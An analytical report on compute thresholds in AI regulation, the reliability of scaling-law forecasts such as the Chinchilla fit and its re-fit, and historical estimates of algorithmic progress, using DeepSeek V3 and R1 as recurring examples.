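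The $5.6 million figure cannot settle this dispute. The H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed, so a cheap training run on H800s shows little about the stricter rules that later ended H800 sales to China. The run does show that training a good model took fewer operations than many people had assumed. That helps companies with few chips, but those with many can use the same methods to train a better model.

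The type of chip was also in dispute. NSDPI (2025), a policy institute at the University of Virginia, wrote that V3 ran mainly on older A100s and that the use of a new H800 system was unconfirmed. But NSDPI also noted that A100s cannot process the kind of 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used, so its account conflicts with the published description of V3's training.

The confusion returned later in 2025, when DeepSeek reported a cost of $294,000 for R1. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* presented this as the full cost of building the model. But R1 started from V3, and the total for both stages was about $5.9 million, which still excludes research. Epoch AI had estimated the additional training at about $1 million, more than three times DeepSeek's figure, but had warned that it did not know how many answers the model generated in training. Outsiders need that number for this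 kind of estimate, and developers seldom publish it.

### What the laws count

| Rule | Threshold | What counts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP, as an indicator | Training compute | In use under the 2025 guidelines |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | All training before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data | In force |
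| EU, modified model | One third of the original model's training compute | Compute used for the modification | In use under the 2025 guidelines |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Training compute | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The original training and later fine-tuning or other major changes | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Training compute | Takes effect in January 2027 |

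Illinois was considering a bill with similar aims in 2025, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested. California's law uses company size as well as compute, applying its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The EU's one-third rule decides when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a model's provider. Such a rule can miss modifications that make a model much more capable, as R1 shows. Epoch AI estimated that the main stage of R1's additional training used 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 19% of V3's total, and DeepSeek's later cost figure suggests even less. Yet this training turned V3 into a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models. If another company had done the same work, it would probably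 have stayed below the one-third threshold.

The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has not changed, although Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

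It is unclear even whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Reaching a given capability takes less compute over time, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a lower threshold would cover many more developers, and evidence that current models above the threshold are fairly harmless would be a reason to raise it.

### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the best-known case for using compute in law. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable and therefore more dangerous. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and calculating it costs little. Developers with more money also tend to use more compute, so a high threshold spares small companies. A developer who uses less compute to evade the threshold usually gets a weaker model, which at least partly achieves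 the regulator's aim.

They propose using training compute as an initial filter to decide which developers must notify the regulator and test their models. The test results, rather than compute, should then determine which safeguards a model needs. A regulator could require precautions based on compute alone, but should be able to lift them if they prove unnecessary.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is too unstable to choose a sensible threshold. Better data and training methods let small models outperform larger ones, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also notes that none of the policies includes a reason for setting its threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than another number. She proposes replacing fixed thresholds with one that changes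 each year to capture a set percentage of new models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index.

Some of her evidence concerns the size of models more than their training compute. She notes that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many weights. But Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6 × N × D formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Llama 7.2 × 10²³, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. The comparison still supports her point, but less strongly.

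DeepSeek-V3 is a stronger example. According to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, the Austrian regulator RTR put the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is more than 11 times V3's total, so the EU's threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk for Meta's model but not for V3. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed every other open model on its benchmarks. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks, but if compute were a close guide to capability, a gap this large should have given Llama a clear win.

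Heim and Koessler can reply that a filter need not rank models correctly if it catches most of the dangerous ones. That is a good answer to complaints about harmless models above the threshold, since a mistake there leads only to some paperwork and testing, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to test. Gupta and Reddie give the extreme example of the Ukrainian military, which uses models with only millions of weights on modest hardware. Heim and Koessler would leave such specialised systems to other laws, which is reasonable for military targeting software but not for a general-purpose model like V3.

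If Hooker's moving threshold covered the top 5% of each year's models, a developer could not be sure whether its model was covered until competitors had released theirs. The rule would also exempt 95% of the year's models even if half of them were dangerous.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Two developments since 2024 have further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Developers now put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful answers more likely. They also let trained models compute for longer on each question. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is more capable. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5.

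Reinforcement learning is a form of training, so the European and Californian definitions already include it. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They argued that later training usually added around 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest comparable case they knew of. Within a year, Epoch AI put the figure for DeepSeek's R1 at 19%, although a later figure from DeepSeek implies only about 6% of the cost of V3's pre-training.

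Counting all training compute is therefore the better rule, but the total can still understate how capable a model is. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If a developer achieves this with 10% more compute, counting the extra 10% hardly changes where the model stands relative to a threshold.

The same is true when a developer trains on another model's answers. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic reported that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. The EU's definition includes the compute for generating synthetic data, but not the far larger amount used to train the model that generated the data.

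Inference is even harder to fit into a training threshold. In Ansari's illustrative example, a capability that would require 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. He finds that none of the threshold rules he reviews attaches any duty to inference. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that laws built around large training runs would become less effective as companies turned to inference-based methods, and that more companies would be able to build leading models.

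Adding inference compute to the training total would not work, because a single dangerous use takes so little. UK AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack. At two operations per active weight per token, a model of V3's size would need roughly 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for one attempt, less than a millionth of the European threshold. Even if long conversations raised this twentyfold, the addition would be negligible. A developer that publishes its weights also cannot know how much inference other people will run.

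Regulators can partly address this by using training compute only to decide which models to test, and having testers give each of those models as much inference compute as a determined attacker would. But this misses smaller models that fall below the threshold and become dangerous with enough inference, so regulators need another way to find them.

### Other criteria and company size

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from a rule's purpose when choosing its criterion. Ideally, a rule against misuse would depend on tests of dangerous capabilities, and a rule about disruption to society would depend on how widely people use the model. They also recommend considering practical questions, such as how early anyone knows the quantity, how easily people can agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. The table applies these considerations to four possible criteria.

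| Criterion | When it is known | Ease of measurement | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly easy, apart from disputes over what to include | Need access to computing records |
| Capability tests | After training | Difficult, with little agreement on which tests to trust | Possible with access to the model |
| Number of users | After release | Difficult for models that anyone can download | Depend on the platforms that offer the model |
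| Company revenue or staff | Before training | Easy | Possible from accounts and payroll records |

Company size does well on every practical consideration, but it can be a bad guide to risk. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general thresholds based on company size because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models, while a large company in another industry might fall under the law for a minor AI experiment. California's law covers a large company only if it also trains a very large model, which avoids the second problem but not the first.

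Spending on AI research would be a more relevant measure of size than revenue, and it would include the experiments that a count of computation in the final training run leaves out. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, while MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million over about a year. A threshold of $1 billion would clearly separate OpenAI from the other two. But two of the three figures became public only because the companies were about to sell shares. Companies that learn from others' discoveries can also build strong models while spending much less.

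The European Commission's power to look beyond compute is more promising. The Commission can consider test results and the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert it to dangerous models below the threshold. This could catch a model like V3, but only if someone tests models that the law does not require anyone to test. A government testing body could do this for models with published weights. For a closed model, it would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

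### Checking a developer's figure

All these rules depend on developers to report their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify such reports. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, as they did under an earlier AI rule in New York, many may not comply.

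Outsiders can check part of the count when a developer publishes the weights. Epoch AI used V3's configuration file to confirm that the model's experts contain about 653 billion weights, which fits the stated total of 671 billion. But nobody can determine the number of training tokens from the finished model, and for a closed model, outsiders usually know neither the number of weights nor the number of tokens.

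Chip-hours are easier to verify because cloud companies already record them for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now. Multiplying chip-hours by the chip's peak speed also gives an upper limit on compute without any assumption about utilisation, since a chip cannot exceed its peak speed. For V3, 2.788 million hours at the 16-bit peak come to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. At the 8-bit peak, the limit is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it, so a regulator would also have to know how much of the work used 8-bit numbers.

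An auditor could require both counts. A developer that wanted to understate its compute would then have to falsify its data and chip records consistently. This check would work best for companies that rent from a single provider. A developer can split its work between providers or, like DeepSeek, use its own cluster, for which no outside billing records exist.

Other signs are less precise. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against companies that try to disguise their training. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. V3's chips would have drawn at most about 1.4 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres draw.

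A meter on each chip would be the most direct check. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and someone with access to the chip's control software could tamper with them. Secure meters exist only as designs. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years to bring them into wide use, so a programme that began now would finish in the early 2030s at best.

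Even a perfect meter would record only how many operations a chip performed. An inspector comparing that total with a legal threshold would still have to find out which operations trained the released model and which were used for abandoned experiments, other models or customers' questions.

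## Scaling-law experiments

The number of operations in a training run measures the size of the run, but not how good the resulting model is. To estimate that in advance, developers train many small models, measure the loss of each (its average error in predicting text), and extend the pattern to a run too expensive to try more than once. Legislation that uses compute to identify capable models relies on the same pattern, as do some forecasts of future AI. But these experiments mostly measure loss, while governments want to know what a model can do and whether it is dangerous.

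### Fitting the formula

The best-known experiment comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the formula

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where L is the final loss, N is the number of weights (usually called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of weights, and the third is the penalty for limited training. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these penalties shrink.

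To fit the formula, a program searches for the five constants that bring its predictions closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, and gave large errors less weight than ordinary least squares would so that a few odd runs could not dominate the fit. Such a search can get stuck at a poor solution, so they ran it from many starting points and kept the best result.

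They published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)⁰·²⁸ ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the token that comes next a probability of e⁻¹·⁹⁴, or about 14%. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher was four times as large, with 280 billion weights, but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher penalties of 0.05 for size and 0.25 for data. Its total loss is 1.99, which is higher than the smaller model's because Gopher had too little data for its size.

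Hoffmann and colleagues tested this conclusion by training the 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the exam benchmark MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Training it took about 190 times as much compute as the largest of their fixed-budget experiments, so this did test extrapolation. However, the result confirmed only that a smaller model with more data would do better, not that the five constants were right.

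### Why two experiments gave different advice

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. They had trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that the best size grew in proportion to C⁰·⁷³, where C is the training compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent close to 0.5, which means making the model and the dataset each about 3.2 times as large. Until then, developers had largely followed the earlier advice. GPT-3, Gopher and several other large models were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, and by the later estimate they were far too large for the compute used to train them.

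Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it over the rest of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model, so their shorter runs ended before the rate had come down.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs, starting from a set-up like Kaplan's and correcting it step by step. The table shows the results on one of the two datasets. The best model size grows in proportion to C raised to the exponent, and R² measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, with 1 being a perfect fit.

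| Set-up | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's method | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| Also counting the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.993 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 | 0.998 |
| Tuning other settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 | 0.997 |

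Lowering the learning rate made little difference, and the last set-up matched Hoffmann's result without it. Leaving the last layer out of the compute count mattered more, because it understated compute by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest. The long warm-up also hurt small models most, since some of them should have finished training before it ended. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that Kaplan's formula relating loss to compute omitted E, the floor on loss, and shows that his results agree with Chinchilla's over the range of small models he used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still attributes the disagreement to Kaplan's use of unfinished runs, which is close to the explanation Porian and colleagues found to matter little.

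The last column of the table shows that a scaling law can fit its data closely and still be wrong. The first line has an R² of 0.999, yet a developer who relied on it would misjudge how to spend a large budget. Errors that change steadily with model size can produce an almost perfect line with the wrong slope, and more runs of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

### The re-fit

Hoffmann's published constants were also wrong. DeepMind had not released the raw data, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered it from a chart in Hoffmann's paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They fitted the same formula to 240 of these points.

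| | Published fit | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Loss for 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss for ten times as many of both | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The original team averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them. This made the numbers so small that the search program stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. The resulting formula implied that about 70 training tokens per weight was best, although Chinchilla was trained on 20 and the team's two other methods supported that ratio. The re-fit also gives about 20.

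For Chinchilla, the losses predicted by the two formulas differ by less than 2%. For a model with ten times as many weights and tokens, which takes 100 times the compute, the published formula predicts a loss just below 1.82, the re-fit's floor for any model with any amount of compute. The floor is itself uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03, but two fits that give similar predictions at one scale can differ at a larger scale on whether a result is possible.

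The published error bars did not reflect this uncertainty. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the interval should be about 50 times as wide, and that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required roughly 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more precise reading of the chart and found an interval more than 40 times as wide as the published one. Its central estimate was about 0.50, so the advice to increase model size and data equally held up better than the formula published with it.

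### How far the curve can be extended

Even when the fitting program works properly, the data alone often can't determine which curve is right. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, applied the standard fitting method, and then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of this was due to poor fitting, but in an example with artificial data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. These are the extremes, so a typical error would be smaller.

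Yet a forecast over the same distance has succeeded. Marin, an open research project, published a prediction for the largest of its Delphi models before training it. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a hosting company's copy of the model's documentation, the prediction used 300 times less compute than the 10²³ FLOP training run and was within 0.2% of the final loss. This is only one, self-reported result, but because the forecast came first, nobody could have chosen the best-fitting curve afterwards.

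The flatness of the curve helps reconcile the two findings. By the re-fitted formula, at about Chinchilla's scale, an error of 0.2% in loss corresponds to an error of about 15% in compute, and multiplying the compute by 14 lowers the loss by only 3%. Predicting the loss of a planned run, as a company needs to do before training a model, is therefore much more reliable than predicting how much compute it would take to reach a given loss. Regulators need the latter prediction to choose a compute threshold.

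Even the first kind requires more than a compute total, because many developers no longer split their compute in the way that minimises loss. They train small models for much longer than Chinchilla's ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a ratio of about 1,875 tokens per weight for Meta's Llama 3 8B. The re-fitted formula gives this model a loss of 2.02, which a developer using Chinchilla's ratio could have reached with less than a fifth of the compute. The comparison is rough, since Meta used different data, but it shows how far compute can overstate what a pre-training run achieved. Outsiders can estimate the loss more accurately if they know both the number of weights and the number of tokens. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that loss is still predictable for models trained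 for this long.

A shortage of text would be harder to correct for. Hoffmann's runs all used less than one full pass through the dataset. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, compared with the roughly 15 trillion that leading models used when he wrote. Developers who run short of good text can repeat it, but a model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula for training on repeated text and checks it on five published sets of training runs, each covering only some combinations of model size, amount of distinct text and repetition.

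### From loss to benchmark scores

Few people care about a model's loss for its own sake. To predict a benchmark score, researchers usually first predict the loss and then convert it into a score using smaller models' results. One common conversion, which Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, describe, is an S-shaped curve:

score = d + a/(1 + exp(b(L − L₀))).

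Here d is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which it has made half that gain, and b determines how steep the curve is. On a test with four answer options, d = 25% and a = 75%. If L₀ = 1.95 and b = 30, a model with a loss of 2.10 scores 26%, one with 1.95 scores 63%, and one with 1.85 scores 96%. If all the small models in an experiment have losses above 2.10, their scores are almost indistinguishable from guessing, and researchers cannot use those scores to work out the loss at which performance will begin to rise.

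*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* found that the average result over many benchmarks was predictable from loss, but left predicting individual benchmarks to later work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) then examined the same study's 46 tasks one by one, and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, larger models did worse, scores rose and fell, the results were too noisy to show a clear pattern, or performance improved suddenly.

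They also found that small changes in method could alter the result. In one comparison, one training dataset looked better when the researchers measured loss on web text, and the other looked better when they measured it on computer code. In another, scores on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in a second, which had used a different number of answer options. Some irregular results come from the experiment rather than the task. On one reading test, there seemed to be no trend because the models' losses were too similar. Better experiments may therefore raise the figure of 39%, but for now it would be a mistake to assume, without checking, that a particular ability will improve smoothly.

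Predictability matters most for individual tasks. A company can plan a product around a model's average performance, but a government worried about attacks on computer networks needs to predict how well a model can carry them out. A prediction that is accurate for the average can be far off for that one ability.

Loss is a better guide to ability if the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that, with the same data, loss corresponds to ability across model sizes and designs. This helps developers compare designs, but it is less useful to outsiders comparing successive commercial models, because companies also change their data and rarely publish it.

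More recent work predicts scores without using loss as an intermediate step. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that if the ratio of tokens to weights stays fixed, the logarithm of a benchmark's accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that such direct laws work only when the model already scores above chance. They therefore help little in predicting when a dangerous ability will first appear.

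### Sudden jumps in ability

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that small models lack but that appear suddenly in larger ones, and that can't be predicted from the small models' results. They called these "emergent abilities". A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps were only apparent, and were caused by the way researchers scored the tasks.

All-or-nothing scoring can produce such a jump. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by a breakthrough. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found this pattern in 19 models. Their overall scores stayed near zero and then rose abruptly, but a trend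 fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger ones' accuracy on every intermediate step. The trend mispredicted only the last step, which needed nothing harder than simple division, so the researchers suspect that earlier errors had accumulated.

Scoring does not explain every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a study by Du and colleagues in which some abilities appeared only once the loss had fallen below a certain level, even with scores that gave partial credit. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a third explanation. In its experiments, otherwise identical models could improve smoothly or suddenly depending on the random numbers from which training began. The probability of learning a skill may rise steadily with size, although any single model either learns it or doesn't. The evidence comes from toy models and partly retrained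 language models, because training a large model many times costs too much. If the same holds for the largest models, a developer's model might lack a skill that it would have learned from different starting numbers.

The argument about mirages offers governments limited reassurance, because a sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score can be a sudden rise in danger even if the underlying skill improved gradually. If an attack needs ten steps to succeed, the attacker benefits only when the model can complete all ten. Evaluators should also measure the individual steps, which can reveal progress before any model finishes the attack. UK AISI, for example, reports how many of the 32 steps in its simulated network attack a model completes.

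### From scores to harm

No scaling law connects a benchmark score with harm. In the biology trials, for example, AI greatly improved novices' answers to written questions but did not clearly help them complete laboratory work. Harm also depends on the attacker's skills, the company's safeguards and the target's defences, none of which depends on the model's training compute.

A model's behaviour need not follow its loss either. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages of text with Chinchilla and used software to rate how toxic they were. The average rating was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, although Chinchilla was much better at predicting text. They concluded that toxicity was largely independent of loss. Neither model had the later training that companies now use to shape behaviour. Developers can also use that training to change what a model does without much affecting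 its position on a scaling curve.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

The Chinchilla formula describes only pre-training. In reinforcement learning, developers try to raise the share of problems a model solves. This share cannot exceed 100%, so any curve relating it to compute must eventually flatten. To predict the result of a large run, a researcher therefore needs to estimate both how fast the share will rise and where it will level off, and the point where it levels off may be hard to estimate from small runs.

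Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point to an early example, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go entirely through reinforcement learning. Small increases in training time led to large improvements, followed by plateaus. Extending the curve from a plateau would have predicted too little progress, and extending it from a steep section too much. Language models may behave differently, but a scaling law that fits pre-training well gives no reason to expect a smooth curve for reinforcement learning.

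Ellis-Mohr and colleagues try to explain a pattern that researchers have repeatedly observed in inference, in which accuracy rises by roughly equal amounts each time the compute per question is multiplied by the same factor. They treat answering a question as a search through a network of skills and derive formulas for the chance of success and the compute required. A simpler calculation shows how such a pattern can arise. Suppose a third of a test's problems are easy, a third medium and a third hard, with success rates of 30%, 3% and 0.3% per independent attempt.

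| Attempts per problem | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 26% | 3% | 42% |
| 100 | 100% | 95% | 26% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 98% |

The average rises by about 31 points with each of the first two tenfold increases because each makes a new group of problems solvable. It then begins to level off. But this average counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, as pass@5 does, so it applies only where someone can recognise a correct answer.

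In the theory by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, an ability can also appear when a model reasons for longer, even if making the model larger no longer helps. The theory is a mathematical model that reproduces known patterns, and they did not use it to predict a new frontier model's performance. It still gives regulators a reason not to treat a scaling curve measured with short answers as the limit of what a model can do.

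### What outsiders can recover

The leading developers no longer publish the scaling-law fits behind their newest models. Besiroglu and colleagues read losses off a published chart, which is impossible when a company doesn't publish one. For closed models, outsiders can usually measure benchmark scores but not the training loss, and they have to estimate the compute.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a large collection of public models to estimate what score a developer could expect to reach after post-training with a given pre-training budget. It estimates the attainable score instead of the average, so badly trained models don't lower the result. A regulator would want a similar estimate for a planned model. However, the estimate is based on methods that are already public, so it may be too low for a company with better data or training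 methods that it keeps secret.

Open projects publish more of the experiment itself. Marin has released Delphi's small models, several repetitions of its larger runs, and checkpoints saved during training. Porian and colleagues have published their data and code. Researchers can use these releases to test how reliable forecasts are, but not to find out what OpenAI's or Anthropic's next model will be able to do.

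### The policy claims

Caputo describes the assumption behind much regulation: scaling laws roughly predict what a training run will produce, so regulators can roughly predict a new model's advance from its inputs and prepare for the risks. He argued that this assumption was becoming less reliable, but it was already too optimistic about specific risks. If a developer plans a run with ten times Chinchilla's compute and splits it equally between model size and data, the re-fitted formula predicts that the loss will fall from 1.97 to 1.92. That prediction does not show whether the model will be able to break into a network. A planned increase in compute is a good reason to prepare tests early, but a modest compute budget does not justify skipping them.

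Regulators could get a more useful warning by asking the developer to record its predictions of loss and important benchmark scores before a large run, as Marin did for Delphi, and to report the results afterwards. After several runs, they would know how large the developer's errors usually are, and would have reason to test a model more thoroughly if its results were unexpectedly good. The developer would have to share confidential information with regulators but would not have to publish it.

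A legal cap on training compute needs stronger support. If its purpose is to keep dangerous models from being built, someone has to estimate the smallest amount of compute that could produce one. They must decide what score indicates danger, then estimate the loss that corresponds to that score and the compute needed to reach that loss. The first step has no formula, the second is unreliable for individual abilities, and for the third, Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits that differed by a factor of at least 14. Later training and inference add to the uncertainty. A cap could still slow developers down, since more compute reliably lowers loss. But Hooker found that existing thresholds lack a justification for the particular number chosen, and scaling laws cannot provide one.

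Long-range forecasts extend the scaling curves furthest. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* uses scaling laws to bound the compute needed to train an AI system that would transform the economy, and combines this bound with trends in spending and technology. The results suggest that such systems will probably arrive within several decades if the trends continue. Epoch AI warns against treating the output as its overall view, and this caution is justified because the bound depends on the part of the curve where equally good fits diverge most.

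Forecasts of the next model can also fail because developers find better ways to use the same compute. Before Chinchilla's release, 73 experienced forecasters had predicted on average that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla reached 67.6% more than a year before that date, using no more compute than Gopher. The improvement came mainly from dividing the compute differently between model size and training data, which a forecast extending the old curve would have missed.

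## Trends estimated from the historical record

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. It comes from discoveries such as Chinchilla's better use of compute. Measuring it directly would mean training models with 2014 methods on today's budgets and seeing how far they fall short of today's models. Nobody will pay for that experiment, so most estimates come from models that companies and universities built for other purposes.

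### Progress as a remainder

An analyst starts with a list of past models, each with a release date, an estimate of its training compute and a score. The analyst then estimates how much of the improvement in scores the extra compute explains, and attributes the rest to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the economic growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain.

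Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. They then assumed that

S = k ln F + b,

where S is a model's position on the scale, F is its training compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The constant k determines how much extra compute helps. They estimated it from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, so that b was the same throughout a family. With k = 0.168, they could calculate b for every other model. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

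The result depends heavily on k, and only three families had enough data. All three were versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A smaller k means compute helps less, so algorithms must account for more of the same improvement. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their range runs from 1 to 50.

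Some problems would remain even with more data of the same kind. Developers increased their compute and improved their methods in the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate. Many developers also never disclosed their compute. Some studies assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Anson Ho, the lead author of two of the main studies, calls this assumption clearly false. The review cites Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting it could lower one of Ho's own estimates of the rate of progress by up to a factor of nine.

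### From three to sixty times a year

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They adapted the Chinchilla formula so that each weight and each training token counts for more in later years. They estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold fall each year that people usually round to three. Extended over nine years, the trend implied a gain of about 22,000-fold, but the team did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in the data.

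In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post for MIRI, Scher (2025) estimated how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once a developer has reached it. He took models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of twelve score levels, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold on an average that gives more weight to the levels he trusted most.

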